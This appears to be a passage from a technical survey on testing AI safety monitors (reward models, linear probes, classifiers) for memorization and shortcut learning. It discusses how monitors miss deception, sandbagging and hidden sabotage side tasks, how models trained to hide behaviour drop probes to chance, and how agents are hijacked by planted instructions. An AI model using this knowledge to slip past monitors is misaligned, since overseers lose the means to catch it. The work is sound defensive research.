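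Contamination has the same effect. If a monitor misses 20% of new dangerous requests, and half of the dangerous requests in the test set have near-copies in the training data, memorizing those copies will lower its measured miss rate to about 10%. A monitor with too little capacity to memorize them would have a measured miss rate closer to 20%. Becker and colleagues found signs of this on CIFAR-100, whose test set contains near-copies of training images. Suppressing memorization lowered accuracy less on a version with the copies replaced, so part of the accuracy lost on the original had probably come from recognizing duplicates. A team that suspects contamination will learn more by removing the near-copies and scoring the monitor again than by measuring how well it fits random labels.

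## What reward models memorize

A fresh test set is weaker evidence about a reward model than about a probe or a text classifier, because another model trains against the reward model's scores. As that model changes, its responses can stop resembling the ones in the test set. Preference labels are also unusually noisy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's widely used collection of human preferences. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores, and a language model trained on the changed labels improved more than one trained on the originals. A reward model that matches 95% of labels this noisy after training has probably memorized many of them.

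### Swapping preferences at random

Reward-model training usually minimises −ln σ(d) for each pair of responses, where d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss from the Bradley-Terry model, in which every item has a hidden strength and people's choices reflect it imperfectly. If the two responses get the same score, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

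For the random-label version, a team flips a coin for each pair, swaps the preferred and rejected responses on heads, and trains as usual. The swaps must stay fixed throughout the run, or there is nothing to memorize. Studies of label noise use a similar procedure, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as standard, but they typically swap fewer of the pairs. At a swap rate of one half, the labels carry no information about preferences, so *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), which flips a related kind of label, treats that rate as removing the signal rather than testing robustness.

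On a pair the reward model hasn't trained on, a random label is equally likely to agree or disagree with its scores. The expected loss is then

½ ln(1 + e^(−d)) + ½ ln(1 + e^d)

which is never below ln 2. A model that scores such responses 2 points apart has an expected loss of 1.13. If the average loss on the training pairs ends clearly below 0.693, the model must have memorized some of the labels. A loss of 0.35 corresponds to about half a bit of memorized information per pair, out of the one bit that each coin flip carries.

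The team has to score the training pairs again after training to measure memorization. During the first pass, training software reports the loss on each batch before the model has learned from it, so on random labels the reported loss stays around 0.693 or higher even if the model is memorizing them. The team should also record how often the model agrees with the coin-flip labels. If every reward difference d is tiny but has the right sign, agreement is 100% even though the loss has hardly changed.

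Even a reward model with unlimited capacity can fall short of 100% agreement with random labels. If the coin flips rank A above B, B above C and C above A, no scores for A, B and C can match all three labels. When a dataset compares every pair among three responses, the best possible agreement averages about 92%. With four responses, it averages about 90%.

Cover's theorem gives the capacity of a reward model whose only trainable part is a linear output on a frozen language model. The difference between two responses' scores is a weighted sum of the differences between their activations, so the reward model is a linear probe on those differences. With 3,584 weights, it could fit random preferences on about 7,000 pairs if no response appears in more than one pair.

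### Reward models trained on random preferences

Wu's experiment comes closest to this test. Wu swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs, then trained two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, for one pass over the data. With 30% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell by only 4.5 percentage points. With 50% swapped, accuracy was at chance, as expected. Wu scored the models only on held-out pairs, so the results don't show how many of the random labels they had fitted.

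However, the scores of the model trained on 50% swaps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with response length, so they were not random. Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N selection, which generates N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. On 200 prompts, with N up to 64, selection by the 50% model did not improve the responses, as judged by the reward model trained on unswapped labels. The 50% model's own top score still rose with N, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimization. This would happen with any reward model whose scores vary, because the highest of N scores tends to rise as N grows.

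In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured training fit using labels with seven levels, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. They replaced every label in HelpSteer2, which has about 8,700 training pairs, with a random level and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result for five passes. The model's fit to the training labels barely improved. The random labels contain only about 24,000 bits, almost certainly a tiny fraction of what a model of that size can store, so lack of capacity can't explain the poor fit. It probably comes from the training procedure, which used a low learning rate and few passes.

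A procedure that can't fit random preferences may still have a large generalization gap on real ones. When Afsharrad and colleagues used the same method for five passes on the real labels, the model predicted the exact level for 60.2% of training examples but only 29.7% of test examples. One possible explanation is that the model learns general patterns in real labels that bring its predictions close to the correct level, so it has less left to memorize.

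Random swaps also differ from real mistakes. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends on the content of the pair, and one of Wu's experiments suggests that it matters which pairs are mislabeled. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences changed the smaller reward model's ranking on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as complete randomization did (44%). Swapping the 30% with the largest differences changed it on 23%.

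### Counterfactual memorization

Random labels measure what a reward model could memorize. To find out what it memorizes from real preferences, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied Feldman's definition of memorization to individual pairs. They trained many reward models on different parts of a dataset and computed, for each pair,

counterfactual memorization = average probability given to the recorded preference by models that trained on the pair − the same average for models that did not

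A pair scores about 0 if every model gets it right, including models that weren't trained on it. If models give the recorded preference a probability of 0.95 after training with the pair and 0.30 after training without it, the pair scores 0.65.

A perfectly memorized random pair scores 0.5 on average, because models trained on it give its label a probability of 1 and the others give it an average of 0.5. A single pair can score higher or lower. For example, if models that didn't train on a pair give response A a 90% chance of being preferred, the pair scores 0.1 if the coin flip selects A and 0.9 if it selects B.

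A single training run is enough to estimate average memorization when the labels are random, because a model's expected accuracy on pairs it hasn't trained on is already known. With real labels, that accuracy has to be measured, which takes many runs.

### What 25 training runs revealed

Verhoeven and colleagues used two collections of conversations in which the users themselves rated the responses. They trained reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each collection, so that every pair of responses was in 20 subsets and missing from five. They kept all of a user's pairs together, because a model might otherwise learn a user's tastes from one pair and apply them to another.

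| | PRISM | Community Alignment (English part) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,396 | about 770 |
| Conversations | 8,000 | 17,800 |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
| Source of the responses | 21 language models | one language model |
| Validation accuracy after one pass | 65% | 72% |
| Validation accuracy after three passes | 63% | 69% |

The reward models were copies of Llama-3.2-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA adapters of 22.5 million parameters. One pass through the training data gave the best validation results, but the team trained the models for three to study memorization. In five runs of ten passes, the training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, which the team takes as a sign that the model had memorized all the data.

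Most pairs had low counterfactual memorization because the models usually got them right whether or not they had trained on them. To find out what distinguished the others, the researchers described each response by 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it refused the request, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They then trained a small network to predict each pair's memorization from these data and calculated how much each feature contributed to the predictions. The network explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. These associations don't prove what caused the memorization, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs.

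The researchers report three patterns.

Counterfactual memorization was higher for easy pairs, where users strongly preferred one response. Training on such a pair made the models much more confident about it, but they did not do much better on easy pairs they hadn't trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation and argue that an ideal reward model would memorize difficult, controversial comparisons instead.

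That conclusion is debatable. Their measure uses probabilities, so a pair that goes from 0.80 to 0.99 counts as partly memorized even though the model ranks it correctly both times. On PRISM, the training loss also depended on how strongly the user preferred the chosen response, which may have encouraged the pattern. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, without that term in the loss. It is also unclear whether memorizing controversial pairs would help. Feldman argues that memorizing a label helps if the label is probably right for similar future cases, and one user's choice in a near-tie is weak evidence of what the next user will choose.

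**Cues specific to the dataset.** In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models favoured much the same language models as the users did, apparently by recognising their style. When a user preferred a response from an unpopular model, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. In Community Alignment, a single language model wrote all the responses, but the reward models did badly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. The team found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the reward models may have memorized something about how the dataset was put together.

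On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too much on features that often correlate with human preference, above all length. They tended to rank a pair correctly without training on it when the user preferred the longer response, but to need to memorize it when the user preferred the shorter one. The most heavily memorized PRISM pairs included some where the preferred response was a single word.

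The reward models also did well on unseen pairs in which the user preferred a compliant response, but had to memorize preferences for refusals. This is worrying for safety because a reward model could match every training label that favours a refusal and still reward compliance with a new harmful request.

To check whether model size mattered, the team repeated a smaller version of the PRISM experiment with a larger model of 3 billion parameters, using eight runs with each pair and two without it. The larger model memorized slightly more pairs, but they were largely the same ones, and the same features predicted which pairs it memorized. Reward models in use are often much larger than 3 billion parameters.

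### The second pass over the data

The most dramatic report of memorization comes from Cohere's *Command A* (2025), which describes a language model with 111 billion parameters. Cohere found that its reward models memorized so much that a second pass over the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". It therefore trained in two stages and used different data in each:

1. One pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs, which a group of existing reward models had relabelled.
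2. Further training on about 350,000 high-quality pairs, with a much lower learning rate and smaller batches.

Cohere gives no figures for the collapse, and other teams have seen much milder effects. Verhoeven and colleagues' models lost only two or three percentage points between the first pass and the third. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length in preference training, found no significant drop in accuracy after five passes. Because a second pass does not always cause a collapse, teams need to check their own training procedure.

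*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) explains how repeated training can damage a reward model. Suppose response 1 is truly 1 point better than responses 2 and 3. The dataset compares responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, response 3 has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it does, training keeps raising its score relative to response 1's, much as a probe's weights keep growing on separable labels. If training continues long enough, the reward model scores response 3 far above response 1, the best response, because of one unlucky label. Preference datasets often contain only one judgment per pair, so a reward model that can tell the pairs apart can make this mistake many times.

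A fixed soft label caps how confident a memorized answer becomes but doesn't stop the model from memorizing it. With a label of q instead of 1, the loss is lowest at a score difference of ln(q/(1 − q)). Cohere used 0.999 for its most reliable pairs, which gives a difference of 6.9, and 0.5 for reliable ties, which gives 0. Zhu and colleagues instead adjust the labels during training, moving each one towards the model's current prediction after every pass. Pairs with many comparisons still move the scores towards the truth, while a single comparison has little influence.

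### Why memorization misleads the model being trained

Suppose users prefer the longer response in 80% of pairs. A reward model learns to score responses by length and memorizes the remaining 20% as exceptions. It then matches every training label, as it would if it had learned when a shorter response is better, but it gets only 80% of held-out pairs right. If a team uses it to choose the best of 64 new responses, it picks the longest every time, because none of the memorized exceptions apply. Further training against this reward model would make responses longer and longer, even for users who wanted a one-word answer.

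*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that training against a reward model improved summaries at first and then made them worse. Held-out accuracy gives only limited warning of this decline. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), reward models with similar accuracy led to trained models of differing quality, and accuracy correlated weakly with that quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how far such training can usefully go. In their theoretical model, the quality of each response is independent of all others, so a comparison reveals nothing about responses outside it. The reward model can therefore do nothing except memorize. They prove that

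average gain in true quality ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here s is the standard deviation of quality, M is the number of training pairs, and p is the chance that any given response suits a new prompt. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's responses have moved from the original model's. For best-of-N selection, the conventional value of K is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

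With 10,000 pairs and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 5.3, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 540 responses. Optimizing harder than that can't raise the limit, and ten times as many pairs would raise it by only about 20%.

Real reward models generalize, but Aouad and colleagues found similarly slow growth in experiments. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model, then tested them on new prompts. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(ln M), and this pattern held when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. For the smallest model, a formula with ln M fitted about as well, so the experiments support slow growth more firmly than the exact formula.

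### Which of these patterns random labels could reveal

Swapping labels by independent coin flips could show that a training procedure can memorize a large share of its pairs. All three patterns that Verhoeven and colleagues found require this ability, but the test could not reveal the patterns themselves. The swaps remove the connection between the labels and the strength of users' preferences, so a team couldn't see whether memorization favours easy pairs. They also make it impossible to predict the labels from which model wrote a response or how long the response is.

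A control task could partly reveal whether a reward model uses dataset-specific cues. For PRISM, a team could rank the 21 language models at random and, whenever a pair of responses comes from two different models, label the one from the higher-ranked model as preferred. A reward model trained on these labels could do well on new prompts only by recognising which language model wrote each response. Success would show that this cue is available, but not that a reward model trained on the real preferences uses it. Holding out all the responses from a few language models would test whether it does more directly.

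Measuring how much a reward model overuses length requires real preference labels. Wu's correlation of 0.39 shows that a reward model can favour some lengths without any real preferences to learn from, but it doesn't show how much a model trained on real preferences does so. A team can measure that by splitting its held-out pairs according to whether users preferred the longer or the shorter response, then comparing the reward model's accuracy on the two groups. The reward model in the example above would get every pair right in one group and every pair wrong in the other.

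## How monitors pass their tests and fail in use

A reward model that scores responses by length gets 80% of held-out pairs right because length predicts preference in the test data too. Probes and text classifiers can fail in the same way when a clue that predicts the label in the test data disappears or changes its meaning in use. Random-label tests can expose clues that identify a particular case, such as a user or a scenario, but they miss clues that predict the label across many cases. Most of the documented failures seem to involve the second kind.

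### Test cases that the monitor has seen before

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a benchmark for monitors of AI agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. The monitor has to decide from the record of an agent's steps whether the agent was hijacked. A language model wrote all 12,536 records. Each is set in a "world", which consists of a fictional user with a name, an employer and a few contacts.

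The standard split assigns records to the training and test sets at random, so 1,868 of the 1,881 test records take place in a world that also occurs in the training set. To find out how much a monitor could gain from this, Pinjari and Saint-Germain built a look-up table that predicts the most common category among training records from the same world, without using anything the agent did. The table was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for always answering "not hijacked". Their simple classifier, built from signs such as messages to outside addresses, was right about 73% of the time.

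This happened because of an accident in scheduling. A separate computing job generated each category of record, and jobs that started together each generated their own worlds. As a result, most worlds in banking, web browsing, coding and medicine occur in only one category, and the look-up table was 93% to 98% accurate in those areas. The email jobs happened to share one set of 47 worlds, and the table was only 47.7% accurate on email, which is worse than always giving the more common answer.

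A control task with one coin flip per world would have revealed this problem. The look-up table would match more than 99% of the random test labels, and any monitor that recognised worlds would score far above chance. But the table would do just as well on the email records, where recognising the world is useless for the real task, so a high control score is only a warning. To measure the effect on the real score, the team has to keep whole worlds out of the training set or replace the names with placeholders, as Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend, and see how far the score falls.

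Other random-label tests would have missed this problem. If the team shuffled the labels record by record, the held-out score would stay near chance. Fitting random labels could show that a monitor is able to memorize a thousand worlds, but not that the test set rewards memorizing them. The control task works only if someone thinks to assign each world a random label, and anyone who thinks of that can also build the look-up table, which needs no training.

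Holding out worlds would still leave other clues in the data. About 29% of the planted instructions mention an address at the same invented domain, ext-audit.com. A monitor could learn that string and catch many attacks, in new and old worlds, without learning anything about hijacking.

### Labels that leak through the wording

In 2026 an auditor examined a probe meant to detect whether a language model believed people were monitoring it. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the auditor removed a single tag from the prompts, but barely changed when the auditor instead removed a random stretch of text of the same length.

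The probe's drop to 0.50 when the tag was removed doesn't settle whether it detected the tag or the belief. The language model could tell from the tag that people were monitoring it, so removing the tag probably removed that belief too. In that case, a probe that detected the belief would also have dropped to 0.50. The result does show that the original test couldn't distinguish a probe for beliefs from a probe for tags, because the belief and the tag always occurred together.

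*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested the same weakness on three behaviours: bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Removing the text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained language models to show these behaviours without stating them in words. On those models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging it was 0.51, close to chance, compared with 0.89. This matters for safety because a team that can read the behaviour in the text has much less need of a probe.

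Some researchers design their data to prevent such leaks. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), the training examples for deception are true facts that the model states after a system prompt calling it either honest or deceptive. The probe doesn't get the activations for the system prompt, because the prompt contains the label. But a language model's activations at each token also depend on the earlier tokens, so the probe may still learn which instruction the model received instead of whether the model intends to deceive. Bajwa and Poesio therefore base their conclusions mainly on other datasets.

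Their sycophancy data show how hard it is to remove a clue completely. A sycophantic reply always agrees with the user, but so do 29% of the replies labelled "not sycophantic", in cases where the user is right. These replies are included to stop a probe from succeeding just by detecting agreement. They help, but a probe that detected only agreement would still rank sycophantic replies above the other 71% and tie them with the 29%, giving it an AUROC of about 0.86. A score of 0.86 on these data is therefore no reason to conclude that a probe has found sycophancy.

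Random-label tests don't catch leaked wording, such as a tag that predicts the label. Shuffling the labels breaks that link, so the held-out score falls to chance and the real score looks genuine. A probe that could only detect the tag would also fit random labels very poorly. The effective test is to remove the suspicious text, score the monitor again, and compare the result with its score after a random deletion of the same length.

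### Why a low-capacity probe can learn a shortcut

A tag is an extreme example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but is not the property the monitor is meant to detect. Style and vocabulary are more common shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* looked for shortcuts in probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts that some of these probes classified correctly. The harmless training prompts came from the Alpaca dataset, and the harmful ones from the dataset in the second column. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly contains only harmless ones.

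| Language model | Harmful training prompts | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
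| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The probes classified most prompts in unfamiliar data as harmless, including nearly all of HarmBench in the worst cases. A badly placed threshold could explain some of this, since accuracy doesn't show whether harmful requests still scored higher than harmless ones. Further experiments suggest that the threshold isn't the only problem.

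The researchers trained text-only baselines, which classify a prompt from its words without using the language model's activations. These baselines only counted words and short phrases. Their accuracy on familiar data ranged from 84% to 100%, and most scored above 95%. So the familiar test sets could not show whether the probes had learned anything beyond vocabulary.

In a further test, GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words in harmful requests with harmless ones but kept the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the results as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, the probes classified 83% to 100% of it correctly. They had apparently learned how harmful requests in these datasets are phrased. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such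 as "How to kill a Python process".

The language models themselves classified at least 96% of the prompts correctly when the researchers asked them directly. The models could evidently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but nothing in the probes' training data forced the probes to rely on that distinction.

Language models that judge text can also mistake harmless content for an attack because of alarming wording. The AgentDrift benchmark includes 1,500 legitimate records that look like attacks, such as one in which a colleague asks the user to forward a report to the company's own audit address. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama-3.3-70B check these records, it rejected 1,494 of them, typically because the content looked suspicious. They had not trained the model on the benchmark's labels, so a random-label test would not apply.

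A capacity check would have flagged the probes, but for the wrong reason. Each probe had at most 800 training examples, and the one on Llama-3.1-8B had 4,096 weights, so it could almost certainly have fitted any labelling. Using a simpler probe or more data, as a team might decide to do after seeing this result, would not solve the problem, because a shortcut is usually simple to learn.

Consider a monitor that can use just one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a prompt starts with "How to". Suppose that half of the prompts do. Training only has to decide which answer means "harmful". On P coin-flip labels, the better of the two choices is right for an average fraction of about

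½ + 0.4/√P

of the examples. With 800 examples, this is 51.4%. Even if the monitor could pick the best of 1,000 independent features of this kind, it would fit only about 56% of random labels. That is a very low random-label fit, but if one of the features happens to match 98% of the real labels, training will find it.

This monitor has a training error of 2% and a random-label accuracy of 56%, so the Rademacher bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that its error on new data from the same source is at most about 20%. The guarantee is correct because the new data contain the same shortcut, but it doesn't apply to harmful requests written by other people.

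Lowering a probe's capacity could even make it rely more on a shortcut. If style varies along a strong direction in the activations and harmfulness along a weak one, a heavier ridge penalty shifts the probe towards style.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing checks for shortcuts without requiring anyone to guess what they are. A team trains a monitor on all but one of its datasets, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the method to probes that detect malicious prompts, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets.

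A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test data. Holding out whole datasets for testing lowered the AUROC to 0.912. Across the study's four main language models, ordinary cross-validation overstated the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Results varied widely around the average. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a model reveal a password, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when the training data contained no other Mosscap prompts. On the Safeguard dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Results also depended on the language model. A probe that had never been trained on InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents, caught 98.9% of them when it used activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none when it used activations from Qwen-3.5-2B. A team can hardly predict from cross-validation which of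 these results it would get on its own traffic.

Part of the explanation is how researchers build such benchmarks. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones. For these, anything that reveals which dataset a prompt comes from also reveals its label. A linear classifier identified the dataset from the raw activations for 89% of prompts. But single-class datasets can't be the full explanation, since accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt.

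A low random-label fit does not guarantee that a probe will work on new datasets. The Llama probe has 4,096 weights and this benchmark has 105,000 examples, so the least-squares formula predicts that the probe would fit only about 58% of coin-flip labels. A probe trained on shuffled labels would presumably have scored near chance on held-out examples. A team with these two results and the cross-validated score of 0.996 would have been confident in the probe and wrong about how it performs on a new dataset.

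A control task that gives all prompts in a dataset the same label, chosen by coin flip, would have given a warning. A classifier that identifies the right dataset for 89% of prompts, and gets the label right half the time on the rest, would match about 95% of these labels. But leaving out each dataset in turn measures how much performance actually drops on unseen datasets, and this takes only a few minutes per dataset for a linear probe.

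Giving probes more weights had no consistent effect on transfer. Fomin also trained probes on the output of sparse autoencoders, which turn an activation vector into a much longer list of features, most of them zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gave the probe 32 times as many weights and lowered its average accuracy on left-out datasets from 81.8% to 74.5%. On Gemma-3-27B, the same change raised accuracy from 68.3% to 76.2%.

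Removing the shortcuts proved difficult. Fomin tried seven standard methods, which changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, so a team can't simply remove one set and keep the other.

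Leave-one-dataset-out scores can still be too high. If several teams collected their data in the same way, the left-out dataset will resemble the others more than real traffic does. Fomin also warns that the method does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt, and random-label tests do not cover inputs chosen to fool the monitor.

### From one kind of deception to another

Deception probes are a good test of transfer because researchers usually train them on artificial lies and hope to catch more serious ones. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) trained logistic-regression probes on simple statements and tested them in more realistic situations where Llama-3.3-70B answered deceptively, including by concealing insider trading and sandbagging on safety evaluations. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

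Apollo Research's deception probes worked on unfamiliar data, so they had clearly learned something general. But Apollo Research reported that the probes sometimes fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. They fired far less on answers unrelated to deception, which suggests that they may partly have detected text about deception instead of deceptive text. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes just by reading the transcripts.

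Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained a probe in the same way on a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B, and scored it on ten deception datasets. Each training pair used the same factual statement with two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. The AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The probe scored highest on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie. It scored lowest on a dataset in which the model was pressured to deny facts it knew, where the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

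In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about the software problems in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers when the role calls for a lie.

They also trained probes with system prompts for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Taking the best of these for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797. That figure is optimistic because they chose each probe by its score on the same dataset. When they split each dataset in half, the probe that scored best on one half also scored best on the other in 45% of cases. By contrast, probes that they trained on each dataset itself reached an AUROC of at least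 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers within a dataset, although some of it may again be shortcuts.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of the activations that transfers. They trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's answers in role-playing scenarios, then tested it on two insider-trading datasets and one on sandbagging. They also trained probes on small sets of principal components, the independent directions along which the role-playing activations vary most. The table gives the AUROC for three probes. The first uses the full activations, and the second uses components that they picked one at a time to improve the score on the new dataset. The third uses 19 components that a language model picked, using only examples from the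 role-playing data, because their meaning seemed most likely to carry over.

| New dataset | Full activations | Picked with labels from the new dataset | Picked by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, written report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

On the other insider-trading dataset, where the model had to confirm or deny what it had done, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

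The picked sets were small, averaging 14 or 15 components for the two datasets in the table. Yoo and Skapars also trained probes on an equal number of components, the ones with the largest variance, and those probes did far worse on both datasets than the probes trained on the picked components. This is close to a direct experiment on random-label capacity. By the least-squares calculation, two probes with 14 weights and the same training examples fit practically the same share of coin-flip labels, so the difference in transfer comes from which 14 directions they use, not from their random-label fit. The team couldn't have found the good directions by looking at the original probe, because the components with the largest weights transferred no better than the full activations did.

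There is also evidence that several kinds of deception share a signal. *Rift* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, so that one detector can work on different language models. A detector trained on Qwen activations recognised deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2. The AUROC averaged 0.873 when the training and test data used different deception templates but came from the same model family. *Rift* acknowledges that the transfer is partly entangled with prompt structure.

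A random-label test would not have caught the probes' failure to transfer to new datasets. Each probe learned real differences between honest and deceptive answers in its training data, so it would have scored well above its shuffled-label results on the real labels. A control task could show only whether a probe recognised recurring scenarios, and the new datasets didn't contain the training scenarios. Finding out how a probe handles another kind of deception requires testing it on examples of that kind.

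### Probes that do better than the text

Several studies from 2026 show that probes can do much more than count words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts that contain the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. The study tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data.

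On four language models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, and the best text-only baseline reached 0.728. The probes had at least eight times as many weights as training examples, so they could have fitted any labels. They still beat the baseline in every fold on every model.

The advantage shrank on prompts from another source. Tsatsos tested the same classifiers on OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes toxic requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The baseline's AUROC was 0.640, while the probes' ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, depending on the language model. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a team that tested for false alarms only on those would have missed the problem.

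Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, found a similar pattern on a task unrelated to safety. Their probes predicted whether a request requires outside information, whether it requires calculation, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. The probes got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of test requests, while text-only baselines did so for 83.3% to 86.0%. On requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes scored 58% to 62% and the baselines 36% to 39%. The probes therefore used more than the wording, but misleading wording still caused many errors.

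*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for probes. Its dataset contains 163,016 conversations from 28 kinds of source, half of which include a statement that the model should know is false. In much of the dataset, an honest or dishonest answer is followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No", with all four combinations represented. "Yes" is a lie only after a dishonest answer, and "No" only after an honest one, so neither the first answer nor the reply predicts the label by itself. The team also ensured that conversation length didn't reveal the label.

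The probes were then tested on AI agents with secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. In a set of scenarios called SHADE-Arena, the best probe detected the harmful steps with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best language-model monitor that read only the agent's actions. In a second set, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The margins are small, but the probes cost far less to run.

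The comparison isn't entirely even. The text monitors could not see the agent's system prompt, whereas the probes used activations that depend on it. A probe that merely detected secret instructions would not have scored this well, though, because the agent already had its instructions in the steps before it began its side task, and those steps counted as harmless. The team also adapted the question it put to the agent before each scoring. For BashArena, it asked specifically about "a hidden side task", since more general questions caused too many false alarms on long transcripts. A team that doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect couldn't tailor the question this way.

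Another of their experiments rules out textual clues. It used two language models trained to pursue different hidden goals. Both denied having a particular goal that only one of them had, so one was lying and the other was telling the truth. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts didn't show which model was lying. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 99.5%. At a threshold set on familiar data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

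That probe was a small transformer that combines activations from many tokens and layers, and it had the highest capacity of the four designs Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. They report that sabotage detection improved with more training data and higher probe capacity. A team that preferred the design with the lowest random-label fit would probably have rejected the best one.

Fomin's results also support using probes, despite the gap between their scores in cross-validation and on left-out datasets. LlamaGuard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 27% of the attacks hidden in documents and other outside data, with false alarms on 3.0% of benign prompts. Fomin's probe caught 53%, with false alarms on 3.7%, even though it had never trained on that dataset. LlamaGuard did better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97% while the probe caught 65%. A shortcut can therefore inflate a probe's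 score without making the probe useless, and a team that has measured how much the score drops on left-out datasets may still decide to use it.

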